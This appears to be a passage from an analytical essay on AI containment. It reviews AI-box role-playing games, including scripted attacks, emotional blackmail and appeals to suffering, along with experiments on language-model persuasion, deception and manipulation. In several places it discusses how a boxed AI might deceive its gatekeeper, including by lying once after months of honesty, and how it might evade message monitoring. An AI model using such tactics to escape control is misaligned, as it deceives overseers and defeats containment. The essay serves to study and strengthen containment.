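Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize self-interest. They point out that in one well-known set of tests, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others stood to lose a £20 bonus to charity, which people often give to voluntarily. Success in these tests is little evidence that an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. They add that controlling AI becomes much easier if the worry about superhuman persuasion turns out to be unfounded.

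The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, agrees that persuasion must have some limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. The most talented person in a village of a hundred will usually be less talented than the best in a city of a million. Someone who had seen only their own village would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, and people who have seen only humans may likewise underestimate how persuasive an AI could be. This is a good reason to expect the limit to lie above the best human so far, but it doesn't show how far above. Even very persuasive people sometimes fail, as Reagan did when he lost elections.

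*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, goes further, describing the prediction as already "being falsified". Its evidence includes an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters most of the time, several suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. The debate participants had nothing at stake, so the experiment doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The other cases had terrible consequences, but nobody can tell how much the chatbots contributed, and they don't compare an AI with a trained human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes that comparison and finds the AI more persuasive. The effects faded substantially within months, but a gatekeeper has to stay persuaded only long enough to open the box.

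Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about self-interest, their prediction covers only part of the danger. Alice builds the vaccine machine because she thinks it is good for her and everyone else. An AI that never got anyone to act against their perceived interests could still send Alice a design with something hidden in it.

Another doubt is that text alone may be too limited a channel for persuasion. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." The post compares a boxed AI to a superhuman chess program that loses to a mediocre player because it is allowed only half its pieces. A boxed AI knows little about its reader and can do little except write. It can't pay her, raise her social status or take her out to dinner, and much ordinary persuasion relies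 on such exchanges.

The post also compares reading a person's mind from conversation to guessing how a computer works from its screen. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. On this view, an AI may be able to try a bribe but not find the string of words that would control a particular brain. According to the post, complete control of a person's behavior is very unlikely, but an AI might match the most charismatic leaders in history and tailor its appeals to many people at once.

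These are strong arguments against the possibility of mind control, but release may require much less than that. Opening a box is a much smaller request than suicide, and the AI might have months of conversation to make it rather than ten words. The chess comparison is also less one-sided than it looks, because strong players have often given weaker ones a knight or even a rook and still won. The result depends on the size of the handicap as well as the gap in skill. *Levels of superpersuasion* also concedes that it has not addressed the objection that the AI only has to succeed once.

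In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier maintains that mass persuasion hardly ever changes public opinion much and that people are too hard to influence, not too easy. Evidence about people in general doesn't settle whether a boxed AI could persuade its reader, because a politician has to move millions of people who are barely listening, while the AI may have one reader who studies every word. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) notes that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits to persuasion, and leaves the upper limit for future research.

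A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* guessed that AI would surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpassed them at persuasion. The commenter reasoned that people's reproductive success has long depended on persuading one another, so evolution has had time to make them good at it, but not at mathematics. The same history should have made people fairly good at resisting each other's persuasion, but it gave them no practice in checking a design from something much cleverer than they are.

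## The AI-box role-playing games

In 2002 Yudkowsky offered a bet to settle whether an AI could persuade people to release it. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents the argument behind the bet as a dialogue. People kept telling him that developers could keep an AI boxed until it convinced them it was safe. He replied that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one beyond the human level, would convince them whether it was safe or not. They couldn't imagine anything it could say to change their minds, so he challenged them to test this. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, in a private chat channel, for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as they liked. If they still hadn't let him out at the end, he would pay them $10.

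The claim in dispute was that a transhuman mind could take over a human one through a text terminal, which no human player can test directly. In a later message to the same mailing list, Yudkowsky described a narrower aim, which was to show that people who couldn't imagine being persuaded were wrong. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* argues that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, their brains have searched and not found one yet, but one may still exist. A human player can test this narrower claim by finding an argument the gatekeeper didn't think of.

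### The rules

The first two games had almost no rules apart from secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol, and most later players have used some version of it.

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, nor does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, but can't bribe or threaten the real person playing the gatekeeper.

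The gatekeeper may refuse to open the box for any reason or none, and may drop out of character to do it. They have to keep talking until the agreed time is up, and may then continue for as long as they like. They can't consult friends. Only the gatekeeper can open the box, although Yudkowsky listed some untested variants with several gatekeepers.

The most disputed rule gives the AI player control over the facts of the scenario. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when testing the cure or reading the AI's code. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the AI player could therefore win in seconds by announcing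 a text that is certain to make this gatekeeper open the box. A commenter answered that the AI should be able to produce only what both players agree it could produce, and the gatekeeper doesn't believe such a text could exist. The protocol already limits the AI player's power, because the gatekeeper can accept that the cure works and still refuse to open the box. The gatekeeper also has the last word in any dispute about the rules.

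The AI-box game was not designed to be fair. Yudkowsky wrote that both sides should have some chance of winning in role-playing, but that finding the AI player had no chance in this game would have been a valid answer to the question.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell played in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let Yudkowsky out. McFadzean knew about Russell's game and had said it proved nothing. Yudkowsky reported that McFadzean's game lasted about four hours in all, so McFadzean gave in long after he was free to leave.

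People then began to offer larger stakes, such as $5,000 if Yudkowsky could talk his way out. Until then he had played only against people who said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them. The new challengers seemed merely curious, but the money tempted him, and he played three more games after checking that they could afford to lose it. He writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won one, lost two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has revealed only two things about his method, that it involved no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

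Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes ones, which suggests that gatekeepers resist better when giving in would cost them more money. Five games are too few to establish that. Even if the stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. But the gatekeeper who lost the high-stakes game also suspected that motivation mattered. He later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and that he didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

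### Later players

The best-documented later player is a LessWrong member called Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013, after a reported six hours. Later that year he beat SoundLogic, an undefeated gatekeeper who stood to lose $40. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage also counts a game he won as the gatekeeper by persuading the AI player to stay in the box.

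Before the game, Tuxedage found out what he could about SoundLogic's personality and his opinions on ethics and AI. He scripted thirty or forty lines of attack, from logical arguments to emotional blackmail, though he expected to have time for seven or eight at most. He sent them quickly to keep SoundLogic from thinking them over. He had also tightened Yudkowsky's rules so that the gatekeeper couldn't type "k" after every message or read something else during the game. A real boxed AI might have few of these advantages, especially if its operators let the gatekeeper take a day to answer each message.

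Another member later asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by his decision. After a fair bit of thought, he said he didn't. He described having gone through something like a "let the AI out of the box phase", which had lasted quite a while. Even a temporary change of mind can defeat containment if the gatekeeper is able to open the box during that time.

So many people then challenged Tuxedage that he took the highest bidders, at $300 to play and $750 if he won. He reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that he lost to both. One of them, Alexei, insisted on controlling the facts of the game. If the AI argued that 150,000 people would die for every day it stayed in the box, Alexei could reply that nobody died in the game's world. Alexei thought he would have lost under the usual rules. That is one player's guess, but it supports the critics who see the AI player's control of the facts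 as a large advantage. The other gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours. He had read Tuxedage's earlier accounts, knew that the attacks followed a script, and deceived Tuxedage to disrupt it. If preparation helps that much, real gatekeepers could presumably prepare too.

Nearly all of these games were played in private. The exception is one that pinkgothic (2015) published with chat logs in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, though the players had to reconstruct one stretch from memory after a computer restarted. Pinkgothic, a keen online role-player, expected to lose and played the AI from inside a closet. For most of the game, the gatekeeper led the conversation with questions about ethics. The argument that seems to have worked came late. The AI said that keeping a thinking creature in near-total isolation is cruel and will wear it down until it stops being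 useful, and that its keepers can then restore it from a backup. It therefore couldn't know whether they had already done this to it, perhaps many times, and it begged the gatekeeper to say that they hadn't. He wouldn't say it, ran out of reasons to keep the AI boxed, and let it out.

Judging from the log, the win seems real but fragile. The gatekeeper released the AI two minutes after the agreed deadline because they hadn't checked the clock. A LessWrong member who reviewed the game accepted the result but disliked the agreed backstory, in which competent people had built the AI, because it might have inclined the gatekeeper to trust the AI. The AI's appeal also depended on the gatekeeper believing, within the story, that it could suffer.

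In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper called Datawitch describes losing to Ra, a housemate. Datawitch had been certain of winning and spent the day before the game idly wondering what Ra would try. They played from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch concluded that "the persuasion power ladder" goes higher than expected and that a real superintelligence would win easily, which Datawitch had already believed. Datawitch does not describe what Ra wrote.

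### A tally

These are the games whose players or results are recorded in some detail. They include one more loss by an AI player, described below. The stake is what the gatekeeper would lose or forgo by releasing the AI.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Stake | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Three later players | Thousands of dollars | One yes, two no |
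| Tuxedage | Leotal | Not reported | No |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not reported | No |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Yes |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | Hundreds of dollars | No |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Hundreds of dollars | No |
| Tuxedage | DEA7TH | Not reported | Yes |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Yes |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Yes |
| Anonymous | Anonymous | Not reported | No |

That makes seven releases in fourteen games, but the true rate is almost certainly much lower, because a gatekeeper who just says no for two hours has little to write about. Three people who commented on Datawitch's post mentioned that they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered how many such wins go unreported. The table also omits SoundLogic's earlier wins. In *All of Tuxedage's Comments + Replies*, Tuxedage recalled seeing four or five published logs, all of them gatekeeper victories, and estimated that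 there were about twenty would-be gatekeepers for every person willing to play the AI. In 2013 he called an AI win "definitely the exception rather than the norm".

Some AI wins are also missing from the records. Tuxedage knew of one by another player, and a commenter remembered a series in which all but one of the gatekeepers gave in, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". Nobody can calculate a win rate from such incomplete records.

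The games do give some evidence of how well gatekeepers can predict their own behavior. Four gatekeepers estimated the AI player's chances before the game. SoundLogic said 10 percent, Alexei 2 percent, the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1 percent and pinkgothic's gatekeeper zero. Those estimates imply about 0.13 releases in four games, and there were two. Tuxedage predicted no better as the AI player. He gave himself a 90 percent chance against Alexei, before they changed the rules, and 85 percent against the anonymous gatekeeper, and he lost both games. Four games that somebody chose to write up are a poor sample, but they are a reason not to rely mainly on a gatekeeper's own confidence.

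### Whether the gatekeepers were really trying

*AI in a box*, a forum discussion, objects that Yudkowsky selected opponents who were open to his argument, intentionally or not. They had to care enough about superhuman AI to hold a strong opinion on how to contain it. Most people don't, and many of them might have typed "no" every few minutes while doing something else. But the staff of a real AI laboratory would also care a great deal about AI, so the sample may be more representative than it looks.

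A more damaging suspicion is that some gatekeepers wanted to lose. One commenter on Datawitch's post speculated that these gatekeepers let the AI out so that others would take the danger of AI seriously. The protocol forbids the AI player to offer real-world reasons like this one, and Yudkowsky says that he didn't bribe anyone or break the spirit of the rules. But a gatekeeper who worries about AI can think of that reason without help. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, raised a milder version of the suspicion in 2002, when he asked what the first gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested that other people question each gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how committed they were. Yudkowsky added this to the protocol page as a recommendation.

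Giving in also has no terrible consequences in these games, since no AI gets out and the gatekeeper loses some money at worst. Gatekeepers released the AI in one of the five games where they stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars, and in all five where they are known to have risked $40 or less. The gap is probably exaggerated, because gatekeepers who win a game with no money on it are the least likely to report it, and because Alexei also had the rules changed in his favor. Still, we would expect a gap if some gatekeepers with little to lose released the AI out of curiosity. The commenter who suspected the gatekeepers of not caring offered to play at ten to one, putting up between $10,000 and $100,000. An AI player with better than a one-in-eleven chance of winning would profit from that bet on average, but the commenter predicted that nobody would take it.

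The stakes in a real case would be far higher, and some would favor release. A real AI might offer a cure, and a gatekeeper who refused it might be responsible for deaths. In the game, money gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after the AI player has convinced them that release would be right in the story. So it is hard to say whether a gatekeeper who held out with $750 at stake would hold out against an AI that could save her daughter.

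The AI players won some games even though the rules handicapped them badly. They were ordinary people with a few hours to persuade someone who knew exactly what they wanted and could refuse without giving a reason. Datawitch made this point in reply to the critics. A real gatekeeper would have to hold out in eight-hour shifts, and a real AI wouldn't need the gatekeeper's consent if it could find another way out. Datawitch claimed only that the wins are at least weak evidence about a superintelligence, not that these differences cancel out the lower stakes. That seems about right. Yudkowsky sometimes calls the games an experiment, but he says the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves it to the reader to decide whether that is better than none.

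### The secrecy

The players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. When someone asked for the transcripts in July 2002, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't want everyone to read them and say they wouldn't have been convinced. People who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if people had a master password like a computer's.

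This makes some sense, because an attack that Tuxedage builds around one man's opinions will look weak to everyone else. A reader who sees through it learns nothing about the attack they would have faced themselves. Datawitch gives a more ordinary reason for keeping the conversation private, which is that it contained things nobody would want posted online and would have gone differently if the players had expected an audience.

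The critics answer that secrecy keeps readers from judging whether a result matters. A reader can't tell whether the gatekeeper gave in to an argument that a real AI could use, got bored, or wanted to help the cause. One person who argued with Tuxedage about the secrecy added that readers can easily accept that an argument would work on somebody else without imagining themselves as the victim, and that the more such arguments they see, the less they will trust a box guarded by somebody else. Gatekeepers might also resist better if they had seen the attacks beforehand.

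Pinkgothic's log was a small test of both sides' arguments. The first commenter wrote that, if worried about a hostile AI, they would never do what this gatekeeper did, which is the reaction Yudkowsky had predicted. But the same commenter also wrote that the log showed "very convincingly" what would happen with a real boxed AI, because somebody else would let it out even if the commenter wouldn't. Another reader called it the best public case for the AI's side so far but remained unconvinced. This suggests that publishing a log persuades more people than hiding it, although one log is limited evidence.

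A compromise is to have a third person read the log and report on it. Tuxedage did this twice, using former opponents as readers, and they confirmed the results and that nobody had broken the rules. A commenter on Datawitch's post wanted the reader to also report whether the AI player had offered a real-world bribe and whether the gatekeeper had let the AI out to draw attention to AI safety. Those answers would remove much of the doubt about the private wins while keeping the conversation private.

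### Where the games fit in the argument

The fourth step of the argument says that a clever speaker can persuade people and that a capable enough AI can find out how. The games strengthen the first part, because people who know exactly what the speaker wants, and have resolved to refuse, sometimes give in anyway. A single honest win is enough to refute the claim that someone who has made up their mind can't be talked round, but it doesn't show how often such people give in. Measuring that takes controlled experiments like those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

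The games support the second half of the step only by inference from a weaker persuader to a stronger one. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this inference because they think trained humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. But if they are right, the games become more relevant, since a human player is then a fair stand-in for the AI. If a well-prepared human can sometimes talk his way out of a box in an evening, the box isn't safe for long, even if no AI ever does better.

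The games assume the rest of the argument. The protocol requires the gatekeeper to talk to the AI and lets them open the box alone. The AI wants to get out because someone has agreed to play it that way. The seven gatekeepers who held out are also some evidence against the stronger conclusion that nearly anyone would give in, though only a human was trying to persuade them.

The protocol also doesn't count any release that the gatekeeper fails to recognize as one. In *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, a player describes losing to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, constantly checking with colleagues and explaining that the law didn't allow some test. The gatekeeper won under Yudkowsky's rules because the AI was still in its box after two hours and twenty minutes. By then the AI had obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock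 video from people's phones, and nanobots it had designed were loose in the atmosphere.

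## Experiments on how well language models persuade people

Controlled experiments can measure what the role-playing games can't, because researchers assign people to persuaders at random and count every result. The experiments test language models that companies already sell, mostly on paid volunteers with little reason to resist. Even so, they provide the best measurements available for the fourth step of the argument, that a capable enough AI can find out how to persuade the people it talks to.

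### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference, in points, between the final ratings of the people they talked to and those of the control group, after adjusting for people's initial ratings.

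The researchers tried hard to find humans who could beat the AI. They began with 132 ordinary people recruited online and another 87 who had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

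| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters closed less than half of the gap between ordinary people and the AI. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. The best human persuader, a debater who had received extra coaching, came within four points of it.

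People within each group were about equally persuasive, which suggests that in a short text conversation a talented persuader can do only a little better than a competent one. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained humans are already close to the limit. The AI's lead is harder for them to explain, unless the AI had an advantage no human could have.

### Speed and length

The AI had an advantage in length and speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the human debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The second experiment tested whether this advantage mattered by improving the human side and slowing the AI down.

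Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, to 9.7 points. This was the largest effect of any human group, but the AI's was still 4.1 points larger.

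The researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' pace, with replies of about 50 words that arrived after about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.7 to +1.6.

The likely explanation is how much information the AI could deliver. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

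This explanation isn't certain, because the researchers changed speed and length together and did not assign the number of claims at random. The experiment can't show whether a long message would be as persuasive if it arrived slowly instead of all at once. That matters for a boxed AI, because its operators could easily delay its answers but might need them to be long.

The result is still the best evidence that throttling an AI, by limiting how much, how fast or in what form it may answer, would make it less persuasive. But the restricted AI kept about 70 percent of its effect and was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion. The AI-box games suggest that a determined human is sometimes persuasive enough to be let out.

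### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured whether the AI could get people to act, which matters for containment because changing a gatekeeper's opinion does not by itself release an AI. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with the AI to raise money for that charity. Each person they talked to had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

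*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to get people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, giving their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

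The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Using facts about the issue to argue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, increased signing by 23.7 points.

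A correlation across eight or fifteen conditions is weak evidence, especially as all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. Still, it suggests that we can't learn from experiments on opinions which AI would be best at getting a gatekeeper to act. The debating experiments may also have tested the wrong kind of argument, because every AI in them had instructions to argue with information. An AI trying to get people to act might have argued differently.

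The experiments also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mostly among people who already did. If the same is true of a boxed AI, the gatekeeper most likely to be talked into releasing it is one who already half believes it should be free, since a conversation might get her to act on that belief without changing it.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

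A hostile AI might need to convince its gatekeeper of something false, such as that a program is harmless. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this kind of persuasion with a quiz. Each of 888 people answered ten questions about trivia, visual illusions or future events, with two possible answers per question. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

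People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 percent when it argued for a wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, raising it to 78 percent and lowering it to 62 percent. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer that Claude recommended 46 percent of the time, but Claude didn't cause all of those errors, because people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30 percent of the time.

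Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in how often people chose the answer it recommended, then lost about one point with each question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. The human persuaders did not decline. Liu and colleagues also found that after people had stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60 percent of the time instead of 73 percent. People who had the same experience with a human persuader kept following advice about as often as before.

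Gatekeepers might not learn to distrust a boxed AI in this way, because it could choose when to lie. In the quiz, Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions where people could see the truth for themselves. A boxed AI might answer honestly for months, giving the gatekeeper no lies to learn from, and then deceive her once about something she couldn't check.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily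 and had similar effects. On average, the model was not detectably better at persuading people of the truth than of the conspiracy theory.

When the model was told to use only accurate information, its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but its arguments for one raised belief by only 4.6. This was partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

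The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the model admitted to people that it had misled them and corrected its false claims, and their belief fell to almost six points below its starting level. A boxed AI would not volunteer such a correction, so someone else would have to notice the deception and warn the gatekeeper before she acted.

In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote the theories. Three did, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that developers can train a capable model not to spread falsehoods on request. It is less reassuring about a boxed AI, which might deceive people to serve its own aims without being told to.

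### Whether manipulation works better

Some of this persuasion was manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they could inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI more effective. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read a set of one-sided cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

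In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 percent when it wasn't. The two versions often had very similar results. Among people whose first choice of investment went against Gemini's goal, 65 percent switched after talking to the version told to manipulate, 62 percent after talking to the other version, and only 35 percent after reading the cards.

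Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear because someone was already resisting. But Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the number of manipulative tactics an AI uses does not reliably predict how well it persuades. Operators who searched a boxed AI's messages for threats and flattery could therefore miss much of its influence.

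The cards also allow a rough comparison between conversation and one-way reading. Conversation was far more effective for investments, but for supplements the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Gemini's safety training may have made it dull on health, where people found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. So being able to reply gives an AI a chance to persuade, but some AIs will use it poorly.

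### Finding out what works on a particular person

Most of these experiments don't test whether an AI can work out how to persuade a particular person, because the AI can succeed with an argument that works on many people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which such arguments fail. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A, but the target starts out preferring C. If the target learns everything, it will choose B. It chooses A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and withholds two others. To find out which facts these are, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and wants.

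The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and was unaffected by rhetoric. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, persuaded it in 6 percent of games, no better than revealing facts at random. Human persuaders succeeded in 29 percent. When the researchers told the persuaders the target's information and preferences, o3's success rate rose to 65 percent, while the humans succeeded in 22 percent. Once o3 had this information, it could work out which facts to reveal, but it was bad at getting the information by asking.

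o3 did much better against people. When human targets played the game with preferences the researchers had assigned, o3 persuaded them in 51 percent of games without being told those preferences, compared with 34 percent for human persuaders, though the difference could be due to chance. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers had to exclude more than half of the games with human targets. o3 asked the targets almost nothing and gave them a lot of information. People often volunteered what they wanted, and some seem to have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without working out what they think.

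A disciplined gatekeeper who volunteers nothing would resemble the program more than the human targets, and o3 rarely persuaded the program without help. Moore and colleagues suggest that human persuaders may have an advantage with people who think carefully about each message, but they haven't tested this. The game also supports Chalmers's advice to keep information about people out of the box, because telling o3 about the program raised its success more than tenfold. But newer models may be better at asking questions, and a boxed AI might have months to learn from a gatekeeper's replies.

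AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* seems to contradict this, because it describes an earlier study of 19 models and more than 76,000 people in which tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their effect. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Many people have never heard the best general arguments about a policy, so those arguments will move them. A gatekeeper has usually heard the general arguments for releasing the AI and accepted the job anyway. To change her mind, an AI would have more need of arguments tailored to her, like those Tuxedage prepared for his game against SoundLogic.

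### What carries over to a gatekeeper

These experiments are good evidence that AI is better than people at persuasion by text. But nobody can calculate from them how likely a gatekeeper is to open the box, because they measure average changes, and release depends on whether one person is persuaded enough to open it.

Suppose gatekeepers' willingness to open the box follows a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15, and a gatekeeper opens the box at 50. About 0.4 percent would then open it without any persuasion. A conversation that moved everyone up by 14 points, about as far as the AI moved people on policy, would raise this to about 4 percent. If the standard deviation were 8, fewer than one in a thousand would open the box after the same conversation. The experiments measure roughly how far an AI can move people on policy, but not how far it could move gatekeepers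 on release, how willing they are to begin with, or how much they vary.

The gatekeeper's commitment is probably her greatest protection, and none of these experiments tests it, because no participant had promised to refuse. Participants risked little and broke no rule by giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition, while a gatekeeper who opens the box may lose her job. Costello and colleagues found that models that made people believe a conspiracy theory had little effect on whether they said they would post in support of it, a sign that people are more careful about acts that others will see. But the AI-box games suggest that a gatekeeper's commitment doesn't fully protect her.

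A warning seems to help less. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice, but wrong advice still reduced their accuracy by 15 points. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, other research has not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Catching the AI in a lie made the quiz takers more careful, so a gatekeeper might benefit more from seeing the AI deceive someone than from a general warning.

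Choosing gatekeepers carefully could also help. Costello and colleagues estimated how much each person's belief would differ depending on whether the AI argued for or against the theory. The difference was about 39 points for the most easily moved quarter of people and 17.5 points for the least. People who trusted AI more were easier to move, and people who used it often were harder to move. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue. These results favor experienced and skeptical gatekeepers. But even the most resistant quarter in the Costello study moved a good deal, and all the study's participants had started out unsure.

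An AI's influence on a gatekeeper could fade or grow over time. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the debating experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. So a gatekeeper who had to wait before acting might change her mind back. But she may talk to the AI every day, and nobody has tested whether the effects of daily conversations accumulate or whether people grow tired of them, as the quiz takers perhaps did.

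A boxed AI could be much more capable than these models, and this is the hardest difference to allow for. AISI found that larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Training a model on examples of successful persuasion made more difference, and could make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one. So a boxed AI that was extraordinary at science would not necessarily be extraordinary at persuasion. But its developers might unintentionally train it to persuade, for example by rewarding answers that people approve of. Trends among existing models also cannot show what would happen if an AI discovered a method of persuasion that no human or model has used.

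### An experiment closer to the box

We would learn much more from an experiment that combined the committed gatekeepers of the AI-box games with the control groups of the persuasion experiments, since neither kind of study has both. Researchers could select and train several hundred people the way a laboratory might, tell them that the AI will try to get out, and have them work with it for several weeks. The work should be impossible without the AI's help, so that nobody can succeed by ignoring it.

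Both choices would need real consequences. A gatekeeper could lose a bonus worth a month's pay by entering a code that gave the AI access to a sealed network of test computers. Entering the code could also trigger a large donation to a charity, so that the AI could truthfully offer a benefit. This would reproduce, on a small scale, the conflict facing a gatekeeper who thinks that releasing an AI might save lives.

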